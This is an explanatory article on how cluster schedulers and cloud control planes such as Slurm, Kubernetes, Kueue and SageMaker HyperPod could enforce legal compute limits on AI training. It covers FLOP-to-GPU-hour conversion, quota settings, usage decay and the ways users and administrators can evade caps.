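# Compute limits enforced by cluster schedulers and isolated cloud control planes

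## Clusters, operators, tenants and the units in which compute is limited

A compute limit is a ceiling on the computing capacity that a person, company or state may hold or use. Current debates mostly concern limits on training and running AI models. Data centers have enforced compute limits for decades, for example to share a university's supercomputer among its departments or to stop a new cloud customer from running up a bill it cannot pay. Two kinds of software enforce these limits. A scheduler assigns jobs to machines and sets when they run. A control plane is the set of services that create, configure and stop computing resources, as distinct from the machines that do the computing.

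Researchers and governments have begun to ask whether the same software could hold AI developers to legal or treaty limits. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies renting out computing power could record what their customers use, check those records against the rules and cut off customers who break them. How well that would work depends on who runs the software and what the limit counts.

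### From one GPU to a data center

The basic piece of hardware is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Training a neural network consists mostly of this arithmetic. Policy papers often measure compute in H100s. NVIDIA launched the H100 in 2022 and has since released faster chips. It sells the H100 in servers of eight, and each server, with its ordinary processors, memory and operating system, is a node. NVIDIA calls a group of 32 nodes, or 256 GPUs, a scalable unit, and customers combine these units into larger systems.

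A fast network connects the nodes so that thousands of GPUs can work on a single model and continually exchange intermediate results. The nodes, network and shared storage together form a cluster. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling.

Newer hardware packs the same layers more tightly. In NVIDIA's (2025) design for its GB200 systems, a node is a tray with four GPUs, eighteen trays fill a rack of 72, and eight racks make a scalable unit rated at 1.2 megawatts. The design extends to 128 racks with 9,216 GPUs, and beyond. Some sites are far bigger, such as Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which holds more than 220,000 GPUs according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026).

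The scheduler runs on a few machines separate from those that do the computing. NVIDIA documents a typical layout for a cluster that runs Slurm, an open-source scheduler common in supercomputing. A user connects through a gateway to a login node, which has no GPUs, and submits a job there. The job consists of a program and a request for resources, such as 64 GPUs for twelve hours. The scheduler, which runs on a head node, first checks whether the user may have those resources. This step is called admission control, and it can include checking the user's quota, the limit on what one account, team or project may hold or consume. If the job passes, it waits until enough nodes are free, and then the scheduler starts the program on them.

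The head node also stores the operating-system image for every node, can reinstall a node from that image, and gathers monitoring data from the whole cluster. Administrators can restart a server even when its operating system has failed, using a separate management network that connects to a small controller on the server's circuit board. NVIDIA's design keeps ordinary users physically off that network. Anyone with full administrative rights on the head node can therefore change the quota, the software on the nodes to which the quota applies, and the log of what ran.

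A public cloud adds another layer underneath. The customer requests machines through a web service, and the cloud company's control plane checks the account's quota before creating them. Usually the customer gets a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that software called a hypervisor isolates from the other shares. Some customers rent bare metal, which is the whole server without the cloud company's hypervisor or operating system on it. In either case, the customer may install its own scheduler on the rented machines. The cloud company's quota then limits how many GPUs the customer can rent, and the customer's scheduler divides them among its staff.

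### Owners, operators, tenants and verifiers

The owner of a cluster holds title to the hardware. The operator administers the cluster and holds the highest software privileges. The two are often the same firm, but neither has to own the building. NVIDIA's 2025 design, for example, allows a customer to place its own machines in a commercial data center and remain responsible for the cluster. The landlord supplies floor space and electricity but has no control over the scheduler.

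An operator that rents capacity to others is a provider. A tenant is a customer or team that uses part of a cluster it does not administer. Tenants may be two research groups in one company or two competing companies, which need far more protection from each other. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* explicitly distinguishes these cases, describing a design that supports several teams but not multitenancy, the sharing of one system by separate customers.

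The governed party is whoever a limit is meant to bind, either a tenant or an operator. A verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or a treaty partner, that checks whether the governed party kept to the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier two tasks. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and the second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. A scheduler's records can help with all of this except finding hidden data centers, because logs from a declared cluster don't cover chips at undeclared sites.

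One firm can hold several of these roles. Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI developers run their own data centers, and they give Meta as an example of a firm that supplies computing mostly to itself. They count such firms as compute providers so that a company cannot escape a rule by labelling its usage internal or by declining to call itself a customer. But their proposal places a provider between the AI company and the regulator, and a developer that is its own provider has no such intermediary.

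Contracts can also change these roles. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced an agreement to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. The provider, SpaceXAI, also develops AI models. A rule addressed to "developers" would therefore apply to both companies. If a rule relied on providers to monitor their customers, SpaceXAI would monitor a competitor at Colossus 1 and itself at any cluster it kept for its own models.

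### Capacity, consumption and type of work

Limits on compute come in three kinds, and each needs different information. US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, illustrates all three. It required companies to report to the government once they crossed certain thresholds, but it did not cap compute. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), but its thresholds remain common reference points.

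A capacity limit restricts what a party can hold at one time, such as 512 GPUs per project. To enforce it, an operator needs an inventory of its chips and a current list of who has which. Schedulers and cloud quota systems already keep both. The order's capacity threshold applied to any cluster in a single data center with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Companies that acquired or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

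A limit on how many chips a team can hold at once does not cap the total compute it can use over time. At the conversion rate worked out below, a team that never holds more than 10,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in under ten months, though with 1,000 it would need eight years.

A limit on consumption restricts the total compute used over a period or to train one model. The order's best-known threshold was of this kind and required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. To apply such a limit, the operator needs a record of how many chips of each type each party had, and for how long. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute budget" for the computing power of a rented cluster multiplied by the time the customer has it. Billing records already contain most of the data needed to calculate it.

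The budget applies to a customer, though, while the order's threshold applied to a single model. A customer with a large budget may have trained one big model or forty small ones. The budget is still an upper bound on the compute used by any single job, even if nobody knows what the jobs were. The bound fails when a developer spreads one training run over several accounts or providers, because each ledger then records only part of the run. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer computing at the speed of a very large training run stands out before the total does.

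A limit on the type of work might allow running existing models but not training new ones. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. A cluster of 256 H100s can perform that many operations in about eleven days, and many harmless jobs are just as large, so records of chip-hours are little help in finding the relevant ones. The operator would need to know what the job is. Heim and colleagues judge that power draw and network traffic can probably distinguish large-scale training from other work. But to learn which data went into a model, someone has to look at the customer's code and data, and providers generally design their services so that they cannot see either.

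### Converting operations into GPU-hours

Laws and treaty proposals tend to count operations, and schedulers count time. The unit on the legal side is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two numbers with fractional parts. The unit on the scheduler's side is the GPU-hour, one GPU allocated for one hour, whatever it computes in that time. To convert one into the other takes two further numbers, the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak which the job achieves:

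GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The H100's listed peak speed is twice its peak for ordinary "dense" arithmetic. The NVIDIA specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats, which store each number in sixteen binary digits. That speed requires sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. The dense peak is about 989 trillion.

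With the dense figure and an assumed utilisation of 40%, one H100 performs about 396 trillion operations per second, or 1.42 × 10^18 per hour. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, which is 702 hours, or 29 days, on 100,000 GPUs.

The 40% is only an assumption. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs, and how much depends on the model, the network and the skill of the engineers. Number format matters at least as much. The H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed, so a developer whose model tolerates the lower precision can do the same number of operations in half the time. The table gives the result for 10^26 FLOP under several combinations, all with dense arithmetic.

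| Number format | Utilisation | GPU-hours (H100) | Days on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 94 million | 39.0 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 70 million | 29.2 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 56 million | 23.4 |
| 16-bit | 100% (theoretical) | 28 million | 11.7 |
| 8-bit | 30% | 47 million | 19.5 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | 14.6 |
| 8-bit | 100% (theoretical) | 14 million | 5.8 |

Suppose a regulator wants to stop training runs at 10^26 FLOP and has operators enforce this as a cap of 70 million H100-hours. A developer using 8-bit formats at 50% utilisation could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP within the cap. To rule out any breach, the regulator would have to assume the fastest case in the table and set the cap at 14 million H100-hours. A developer using 16-bit formats at 40% utilisation would then reach the cap at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the intended limit. No cap avoids both errors, because the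 scheduler records neither utilisation nor number format.

The same ambiguity affected the executive order's capacity threshold, which named no number format. About 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second in dense 16-bit arithmetic, and about 51,000 do so in 8-bit. US export controls instead use total processing performance, which weights a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. The amount of compute in a GPU-hour can also vary within one site. Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and GB200s, so its operator has to keep a separate count for each type of chip.

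GPU-hours are a loose proxy for FLOP. Multiplying them by the chip's peak speed in the fastest number format a job could have used gives an upper bound on the operations the job performed. A closer estimate requires measurements from the chips or the equipment around them.

### Limits on tenants and limits on operators

All of these calculations assume that the ledger is accurate, which is often reasonable when the governed party is a tenant. The tenant can open a second account, disguise its work or look for a flaw in the software, but it does not administer the machines that hold the inventory, the quota settings and the log. The security problem is to keep a user with few privileges within its limits, and operators have a commercial interest in solving it because they sell the compute that the tenant would otherwise take for free.

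When a compute limit applies to the cluster's operator, that firm also administers the head node, so it sets its own quota and writes its own log. A verifier that asks how many GPU-hours were used has to rely on the firm's figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check whether a reported training figure was accurate.

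Holding tenants to a limit and holding the operator to one are different security problems, even where the software is identical. Cloud companies' quota systems, Slurm and Kubernetes, the open-source system many companies use to run their programs, all exist to hold tenants to limits the operator chooses. Could any of them hold the operator to a limit someone else chooses, and if not, what would a verifier have to add?

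## How Slurm admits, counts and stops jobs

Slurm consists of several cooperating programs. The controller, slurmctld, schedules jobs from the head node. A smaller program, slurmd, runs on each compute node and launches the jobs the controller sends it. SlurmDBD manages a database of users, limits and past jobs. SchedMD, which develops Slurm, documents these programs in enough detail to trace a single job, such as a request for 64 GPUs for twelve hours, from submission to the final record.

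### The path of one job

The user submits the job with a command such as sbatch. Slurm allocates no GPUs unless the user explicitly requests them, according to SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling*.

The controller then has to establish who sent the request. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes two main tools for this, the separate program MUNGE and a plugin included with Slurm since version 23.11. Both produce a credential that confirms the sender's user ID, and both depend on a secret key shared by every machine in the cluster. Ordinary users cannot read the key file, because anyone who could would be able to send requests in another user's name. Some sites also accept signed login tokens. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* equates the power to create these tokens with the power of root, the Linux account with unrestricted rights.

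Next, the controller passes the request to the site's job-submit plugin, if it has one, which is usually a short script that the site's administrators write. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the controller runs the plugin whichever command the user typed, and the script can log, change or reject the request. The controller also runs it when someone modifies a job, so the script can catch a user who submits a small job and enlarges it later.

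The controller also looks up the user's association, a database entry that links a cluster, an account, a user and, optionally, a partition (a named group of nodes). Accounts form a tree, for example a university with departments and research groups below it, and administrators can set limits at any level. Each job runs under a quality of service, or QOS, a named set of priorities and limits. If a job would exceed a limit, Slurm normally leaves it in the queue and records the reason. Administrators can set a QOS flag that makes Slurm reject any job that would exceed a limit on its own.

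Jobs that pass these checks wait in order of priority. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives the formula, a weighted sum of factors including the job's size, its time in the queue and its account's fair share. The fair-share factor compares what an account has used with the portion of the cluster it was promised. Unlike a quota, it never stops an account from running jobs. Jobs from an account that has used more than its share run when the machine would otherwise be idle.

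Once enough nodes are free, slurmd starts the program and gives it an environment variable that lists the job's GPUs. NVIDIA's software uses only the GPUs listed, but a program can overwrite the variable. Cgroups, a feature of the Linux kernel, are harder to bypass and can block a job's access to the other GPUs on the same server. Slurm uses cgroups for this only if the administrators have configured it to.

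When the job ends, the database has a record of who ran it, on what, and for how long. Our 64-GPU job uses 46,080 GPU-minutes if it runs its full twelve hours. Slurm can also record each GPU's memory use and utilisation. Utilisation here is the share of time the chip was busy at all, so it cannot be used as the share of peak arithmetic that the FLOP conversion requires.

### Limits on GPUs held and GPU-minutes used

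Slurm calls anything it can count or cap a trackable resource, or TRES. It tracks processors, memory, energy and nodes by default, but not GPUs. Administrators need to add GPUs to the AccountingStorageTRES setting, according to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*. They can then apply the limits below, which SchedMD's *Resource Limits* defines.

| Setting | What it caps, applied to GPUs | What Slurm does at the limit |
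|---|---|---|
| GrpTRES | GPUs that an account and everything below it hold at once | Holds new jobs until GPUs come free |
| GrpTRESMins | GPU-minutes that the same group uses over time | Kills the group's running GPU jobs and starts no new ones |
| MaxTRESPerJob | GPUs in a single job | Holds the job, or refuses it if the QOS has the refusal flag |

GrpTRES limits capacity and GrpTRESMins limits consumption. MaxTRESPerJob alone does little to limit total use, because a user limited to 512 GPUs per job could run ten such jobs at once.

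When several limits apply to the same job, Slurm resolves most of them by checking in a fixed order, normally the QOS, then the user, then the accounts above, and applying the first value it finds. A QOS can therefore override a lower limit on a user. For example, if the user's association allows 8 GPUs per job and the QOS allows 64, the job may have 64. Grp limits work differently within the account tree, where a department's cap still applies even if a user below it has a higher one.

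Slurm enforces none of these limits until an administrator sets AccountingStorageEnforce in its configuration file. The setting takes a list of options. The "associations" option makes Slurm reject users who have no entry in the database, "limits" turns on the numerical caps, and "qos" requires every job to run under a valid QOS.

Some administrators set limits without fully enabling enforcement. In a SchedMD support ticket, *Experiencing issue when have "AccountingStorageEnforce" in slurm.conf*, an administrator described a ten-node cluster with a cap of four GPUs per user. The cap was in the database, but Slurm did not apply it because the configuration file lacked the enforcement line. The administrator found out when a user complained. In *enforce Qos to users* (2025), a thread on the Slurm mailing list, another administrator had set "associations" and "limits" but left out "qos". Users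 got around a GPU limit by naming a different QOS when submitting jobs.

Under the "safe" option, Slurm starts a job only if it can run to its time limit within the account's remaining minutes. By default, Slurm starts a job as long as its account is still below the GrpTRESMins cap. If an account has 40,000 GPU-minutes left and submits the 64-GPU job, which needs 46,080, Slurm starts it and kills it about ten and a half hours later, and the user loses whatever the program had not saved. Under "safe", the job would wait.

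In exchange, SchedMD states that "safe" lets a job that has started finish even if an administrator lowers the cap in the meantime. A regulator who ordered a lower cap halfway through a training run would therefore also have to get the job cancelled. Deleting the account's association would do that, because Slurm immediately cancels every job that belongs to a deleted association.

### A cap of 10^26 FLOP that never binds

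GrpTRESMins counts GPU-minutes, so the cap of 70 million H100-hours for 10^26 FLOP becomes 4.21 billion GPU-minutes. An administrator could enter that number for a developer's account. If the account uses 100,000 GPUs constantly, it consumes 144 million GPU-minutes a day and should reach the cap after 29 days.

On a cluster with Slurm's default settings it never would, because the usage counter decays. Past usage loses half its weight over a period called PriorityDecayHalfLife, which is seven days by default and 14 days in one of SchedMD's sample configurations. The decay exists for fair share, so that a group that was busy in spring does not wait at the back of the queue all summer. It also reduces the usage counted against the cap because, as Mevik (2022) told another user in *GrpTRESMins and GrpTRESRaw usage*, Slurm keeps the usage for fair share and for the cap in the same internal variables.

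If an account uses r GPU-minutes a day and the half-life is H days, the counter after t days of constant use stands at

recorded usage = r × H ÷ ln 2 × (1 − 2^(−t/H))

As t grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the counter levels off at r × H ÷ ln 2. For 100,000 GPUs and a 14-day half-life, that is 144 million × 14 ÷ 0.693, or about 2.9 billion GPU-minutes, 69% of the cap. When true usage passes the cap of 4.21 billion on day 29, the counter is at 2.2 billion. After a year, the developer would have performed about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twelve times the threshold, and Slurm would not have stopped any jobs. The default seven-day half-life halves the plateau to 1.45 billion.

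Larger clusters do reach the cap, but late. The table assumes constant use, the same 4.21 billion cap and a 14-day half-life.

| GPUs in use | Counter levels off at | Days to cap without decay | Days to cap with decay | FLOP performed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.45 billion | 58 | never | no bound |
| 100,000 | 2.91 billion | 29 | never | no bound |
| 150,000 | 4.36 billion | 19 | 68 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
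| 200,000 | 5.82 billion | 15 | 26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

SchedMD acknowledges beside the 14-day sample configuration that hard limits "will have less effect" under decay. An administrator can turn decay off by setting the half-life to zero, but SchedMD then requires Slurm to reset every counter to zero periodically, at an interval between a day and a year. With a monthly reset, the cap becomes 10^26 FLOP per calendar month. A developer with 200,000 GPUs could start a run on 17 March, use almost all of March's allowance by midnight on the 31st, and continue under April's. By mid-April the run would have reached nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP without a pause.

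Slurm's NoDecay flag is the option that suits a legal threshold. SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)* describes it as exempting a QOS from both decay and reset, so a spent allowance does not refill by itself. The cap must be on the QOS for this to work. Yarom (2020), in *NoDecay on accounts (or on GrpTRESMins in general)*, tested the flag and found that the QOS counter kept its value while the account's counter continued to decay. Yarom wanted a permanent cap for each of many accounts and could find no solution except a separate QOS for every account on every cluster. The developer's users must also have no access to any other QOS, because the counter covers only jobs that run under the capped one.

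Decay reduces the usage counter but does not change the job records, so anyone with access to the database can add up the GPU-minutes of past jobs to get the undecayed total. A regulator who relied on Slurm to stop a run at the threshold would need the NoDecay setting. The job records would be enough to check afterwards whether a developer had crossed the threshold, if they were complete and accurate.

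### How ordinary users get past a limit

An ordinary user cannot edit the database, read the shared key or change the controller's configuration. On a carefully configured cluster, these restrictions are enough to keep users within their limits. Most known ways around the limits depend on a missing setting.

Users can exceed a cap on a particular GPU model if they request GPUs without naming a model. For example, if an administrator limits each user to one "tesla" GPU and a user asks for two GPUs of any model, Slurm does not apply the cap and may allocate two teslas. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and recommends a job-submit script that rejects any GPU request without a model name. A cluster with several generations of chips would need such a script to cap use of the fastest ones.

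Direct login is a more serious gap. A user who can connect to a compute node through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a remote machine, can start a program there without submitting a job, so Slurm neither checks the program against a limit nor records it. SchedMD supplies a module, described in SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt*, that refuses logins from users who have no job on the node and attaches other users' sessions to their running job. By default, the module may let a user in unconfined if it fails, and SchedMD advises sites to change this setting before going into production.

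Commercial services have the same problem. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, sells a managed version of Slurm whose compute nodes have accepted SSH by default since version 8.0. CoreWeave's *pam_slurm_adopt*, updated in December 2026, states that the company does not configure the module for its customers. Until a customer does, any user with an SSH key on the nodes can log in to any of them and run work that Slurm does not account for. Blocking users who have no job on a node is not always enough. Ratnasamy (2026), in *pam_slurm_adopt*, reported a cluster where users could log in to a node where they had a small job running and use more of the machine than Slurm had allocated.

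Shared logins are harder to fix with software, because Slurm tracks usage by user name, not by person. If five researchers share one login, its limits apply to the five together, and the record does not show who ran which job. Conversely, a person with two logins under different accounts has two allowances, and only a cap on an account above both would limit that person's total usage.

No such account exists above the level of a cluster. Every association includes the cluster's name, so a team with access to two clusters has a separate counter on each, even when both report to the same database. A cluster that a developer rents elsewhere has its own database and does not appear in the shared one. Even on the same cluster, new associations do not inherit existing usage, according to ManKier's *sacctmgr*, an online copy of the manual for Slurm's account tool, but a cap on the parent account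 still applies.

### What an administrator can change

Slurm lets a site give users different levels of administrative power. The most limited administrative role in SchedMD's *User Permissions* is the coordinator, who typically manages one account. Coordinators can add users, change limits and cancel jobs within their own account, but they cannot raise a limit above the parent account's limit. This constrains, for example, a department head who shares out an allowance set by the computing center.

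Slurm has a database role above coordinator called "operator", which is held by individual staff members, not by the organisation. People with this role can add, change or delete any user or account, and can give the same role to others. Full administrators can also change anything on the running controller. Both groups can lift a compute cap with ordinary Slurm commands, without breaking into the system or altering its code.

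An administrator can raise a GrpTRESMins cap with one command, and the change takes effect immediately. The same tool can reset the usage counter of a NoDecay QOS to zero, which is how SchedMD expects sites to renew an allowance. Slurm multiplies the usage it counts by a number called the UsageFactor, which is set for each QOS. Computing centers use it to count urgent jobs at double their usage, or jobs that can wait at half. If the factor is zero, a job adds nothing to the counter, however many GPUs it occupies.

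Someone who can edit the configuration file can also remove the enforcement line, which leaves every limit visible in the database but without effect, as in the support ticket. With the option "nojobs" set, Slurm keeps no account of any job on the system, according to SchedMD. The login module always admits root. All of these powers have legitimate uses in running a cluster, and they weaken a compute limit only when the limit is meant to bind the administrators' employer.

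### Slurm at a small research cluster

*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes how DHinfra.at, an Austrian project that provides GPUs to humanities researchers, uses Slurm. The system has 20 GPUs in Graz and six in Krems, and a team equivalent to about one and a half full-time staff built and runs it. Slurm, which the paper calls the resource authority, allocates GPUs both to researchers' own jobs and to the language models that the project hosts. SlurmDBD keeps the only job history. Opening a notebook in a web browser also starts a Slurm job.

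The hosted models, though, run as Slurm jobs under a single trusted service account. Researchers at partner institutions send requests to them over the internet and need no account on the cluster. Slurm therefore records that the service account held, say, eight H200s for a week, but not who used the models during that time. A separate program gives each research project a daily and a weekly budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) and rejects new requests once the budget is used up. An outsider would need both sets of records to work out which project had used how much of the cluster.

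The project also limits its own administrative powers. The web service that receives requests for privileged changes, such as a new project or SSH access, cannot carry them out. It stores each request in a queue, and a separate program with the necessary rights acts only after approval. This separation limits the damage if an attacker takes over the web service. The queue also records who approved each request and why, which helps the team trace mistakes. However, these records are in the project's own database, so an outside verifier would still depend on the project to keep them intact.

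Much larger machines also use Slurm. In *Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) describe choosing it for a British supercomputer with 5,448 GPUs because it was the quickest option to set up. They planned to add Kubernetes later, partly so that several users could share one large node and partly because machine-learning teams increasingly preferred it.

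## How Kubernetes admits jobs and rations GPUs

The Isambard-AI team has since run Slurm and Kubernetes on the same machine. In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) describe reserving a group of nodes in Slurm, so that no user's Slurm job could start there, and installing Kubernetes on them. They expect Slurm to keep scheduling the largest workloads and want Kubernetes for services such as hosted AI models and for research on sensitive medical data.

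Kubernetes runs containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together on one node. Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, typically one per team. Google designed Kubernetes mainly for services that run indefinitely, such as websites, and its built-in limits restrict what a team can run at one time, regardless of its past use.

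### From request to running pod

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 64 GPUs, using eight pods with eight GPUs each. She usually submits a Job object, and Kubernetes creates the pods from it. She submits the Job to the API server, the program through which users and most parts of the cluster read and change the cluster's state.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API server first authenticates the request, establishing the sender's username from a certificate or token. It then checks whether that user may perform the action in that namespace. If a cluster has several authorisation modules, approval from one of them is enough. Admission control comes third, and rejection by any admission module ends the request. These modules can also read and change the contents of the submitted object, so their decisions can depend on how many GPUs it requests. Once a request passes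 these checks, the API server writes the object to etcd, the cluster's database.

One admission module enforces quotas. An administrator creates a ResourceQuota object in the team's namespace with a line such as "requests.nvidia.com/gpu: 4" (an example from Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*). The API server adds up the GPUs requested by all unfinished pods in the namespace, including those still waiting for a node, and rejects any new pod that would take the total over the limit. With a quota of 60, the API server would accept the researcher's Job, because the Job itself holds no GPUs. Kubernetes would then create seven of the Job's pods and fail to create the eighth.

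A namespace without a ResourceQuota has no such limit. Quotas also don't account for how many GPUs the cluster has. If they add up to more than that, teams get GPUs on a first-come, first-served basis.

Next, the Kubernetes scheduler chooses a node for each pod. By default it places pods one at a time, so two large jobs can each get half the GPUs they need and wait for each other indefinitely. The pods already placed hold their GPUs while they wait, and a ledger of GPU-hours would count that time in full. Gang scheduling prevents this by placing a whole group of pods or none of them. Kubernetes moved its built-in version to beta in August (*Kubernetes v1.37*, 2026).

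On the node, an agent called the kubelet starts the containers. In the older system, a program from the chip's maker, called a device plugin, reports the node's GPU count to the kubelet. When a pod arrives, the plugin supplies the device files and settings that the pod's containers need to reach their assigned GPUs. A newer system, dynamic resource allocation, lets users describe the device they want in a claim, and the scheduler picks specific GPUs that match. Kubernetes (2025) declared the core of this system stable in version 1.34. The newer system's drivers can also serve old-style requests without a device plugin, a feature that became stable in version 1.37.

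Kubernetes applies quotas on claims by device class, a named category of hardware. If two classes match the same GPUs, claims made through one would not count toward the other's quota. Slurm has a similar gap when a user requests GPUs without naming a model.

### Queues, borrowing and eviction in Kueue

ResourceQuota refuses pods but does not queue jobs. Kueue, an add-on from the Kubernetes project, queues them. According to Kueue's *Overview*, Kueue decides when a job may start, and the Kubernetes scheduler decides where its pods go. Kueue keeps a new job suspended, with no pods created, until it has reserved quota for the whole job. The researcher's 64-GPU job would therefore wait instead of starting with only seven of its pods.

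Users submit jobs to a LocalQueue in their namespace. Each LocalQueue feeds a ClusterQueue, which holds the quotas. LocalQueues in several namespaces can feed the same ClusterQueue, so one limit can cover a team that works in all of them. The basic limit is the nominal quota, but administrators can also group ClusterQueues into a cohort, whose members may borrow each other's unused quota.

Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas* includes a sample configuration for two teams that share processors. The same arrangement with GPUs might give team A a nominal quota of 48 and a borrowing limit of 32, and team B a nominal quota of 80 and no borrowing limit. A 64-GPU job from team A exceeds the team's nominal quota by 16, so Kueue admits it only if team B has at least 16 GPUs of its quota unused. Team A cannot hold more than 80 GPUs, even if team B is using none.

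Team B may want its GPUs back before the job ends. If its queue's preemption setting allows it, Kueue can evict workloads from any queue in the cohort that is above its nominal quota. According to Kueue's *Preemption*, the standard algorithm considers the lowest-priority workloads first and, among equals, the most recently admitted. Kueue evicts whole workloads, so Team A would lose all 64 GPUs, although it had borrowed only 16, along with any unsaved progress.

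The most a team can use is therefore its nominal quota plus its borrowing limit. Team B has no borrowing limit set, so it could use all 128 GPUs when team A is idle. To hold team B to 80 GPUs, an administrator would set its borrowing limit to zero.

Kueue can also convert different chips into a common unit. In one sample configuration, a GPU of the first type counts as 10 credits and one of the second type counts as 40. If an administrator set the credits in proportion to peak speed, one quota could cap a team's total computing power across several generations of chips. Such a quota would suit a legal capacity limit written in operations per second better than a GPU count would.

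By default, Kueue ignores jobs that lack a label naming their queue, so none of this applies to them. Verda, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, supplies clusters with Kueue installed and a default quota so high that it is effectively unlimited. To enforce a limit, its customers have to set a lower quota and make sure their users' jobs carry the label.

### Team quotas in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod

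Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a managed version of this system. Its SageMaker HyperPod service provides clusters for training AI models, and the service's task governance option uses Kueue to divide a cluster among a customer's teams. According to AWS's *Allocating compute quota in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance*, administrators can allocate whole servers or individual accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). If they give a team two of a server's eight GPUs, the software by default also allots the team a quarter of the server's processor cores and memory.

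Suppose a company has sixteen such servers, or 128 GPUs, and gives its language team a quota of 64 with no right to borrow. The team is running a job on 48 GPUs, and the rest of the cluster is idle. A team member submits a second job that needs 24 GPUs, naming the team's namespace and queue in the command. The two jobs together would use 72 GPUs, eight more than the team's quota, so the second job waits even though 80 GPUs are free. If the administrators let the team borrow at least eight GPUs from other teams, the job can start at once.

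Kueue checks quota before the Kubernetes scheduler looks for a node, and it applies the same check even when hardware is idle. A compute limit has to work this way, because one that applied only when the cluster was full would just decide whose jobs run first. But the customer's own administrators set the quotas and can change them with a single command. AWS uses other mechanisms to limit the customer as a whole.

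### Rules that refuse a job

Quotas add up what a team holds. Administrators can also write admission policies, which test each request against a rule. Kubernetes has a built-in type, the ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, whose rules are short expressions that the API server evaluates itself. The core of a policy that caps each Job at 64 GPUs could look like this:

```yaml
variables:
- name: gpusPerPod
  expression: >-
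    object.spec.template.spec.containers.map(c,
      has(c.resources) && has(c.resources.limits) &&
      "nvidia.com/gpu" in c.resources.limits
      ? quantity(c.resources.limits["nvidia.com/gpu"]).asInteger()
      : 0).sum()
validations:
- expression: "variables.gpusPerPod * object.spec.parallelism <= 64"
  message: "A job may use at most 64 GPUs"
```

The first expression adds up the GPUs requested by the containers in one pod. The second multiplies that sum by the number of pods that may run at once and checks that the result is at most 64. The researcher's Job passes with eight pods of eight GPUs each, but the API server would refuse it with nine.

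The rule is easy to sidestep on its own. A user can submit ten Jobs of 64 GPUs each, as under Slurm's per-job cap, or create pods directly, which the rule does not apply to. The expression also does not count GPUs that a pod requests through a claim, because those appear in a different field. An administrator would need a similar rule for every kind of object that can start GPU work, and a quota on the total.

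Commercial products have such rules built in. NVIDIA's *Policies and Rules* describes the rules in Run:ai, the company's software for sharing GPUs on Kubernetes. Administrators can limit how long a workload runs, how long it sits idle and which types of node it may use, and Run:ai stops a workload that reaches a time limit. A job limited to 64 GPUs and twelve hours can use at most 768 GPU-hours. However, a user can save the model's state and continue training in the next job. The rules also cover only workloads that Run:ai manages.

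### What a budget of GPU-hours would take

Slurm can stop an account that has used up its GPU-minutes, if administrators configure it carefully. ResourceQuota and Kueue's quota can't do this because they limit how much GPU capacity jobs can claim at once, not how much they consume over time. *Cluster Queue* defines Kueue's quota as the amount available to a queue "at a specific time".

Kueue keeps a record of past usage for its own version of fair share. Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* describes the record as a decaying average that closes half of the remaining gap to current usage in each half-life, which is a week in the sample configuration. If a team starts using 64 GPUs constantly, the figure reaches 32 after one week, 48 after two and 56 after three. After a year it is 64, and the team has used about 560,000 GPU-hours. The figure measures a recent rate, so nobody can recover total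 usage from it. It also affects only the order of admission. Red Hat's guide to its own edition of Kueue (2026) notes that this kind of fair sharing never evicts a running workload.

A cumulative budget therefore needs extra software. For policies that ResourceQuota cannot express, the Kubernetes documentation suggests writing a controller, a program that watches quota usage and adjusts the limits. A budget controller would record when each GPU pod started and ended, multiply its running time by its number of GPUs, and keep the running total in a separate database, because Kubernetes does not permanently store records of finished pods. When a team had used up its budget, the controller would set the team's quota to zero.

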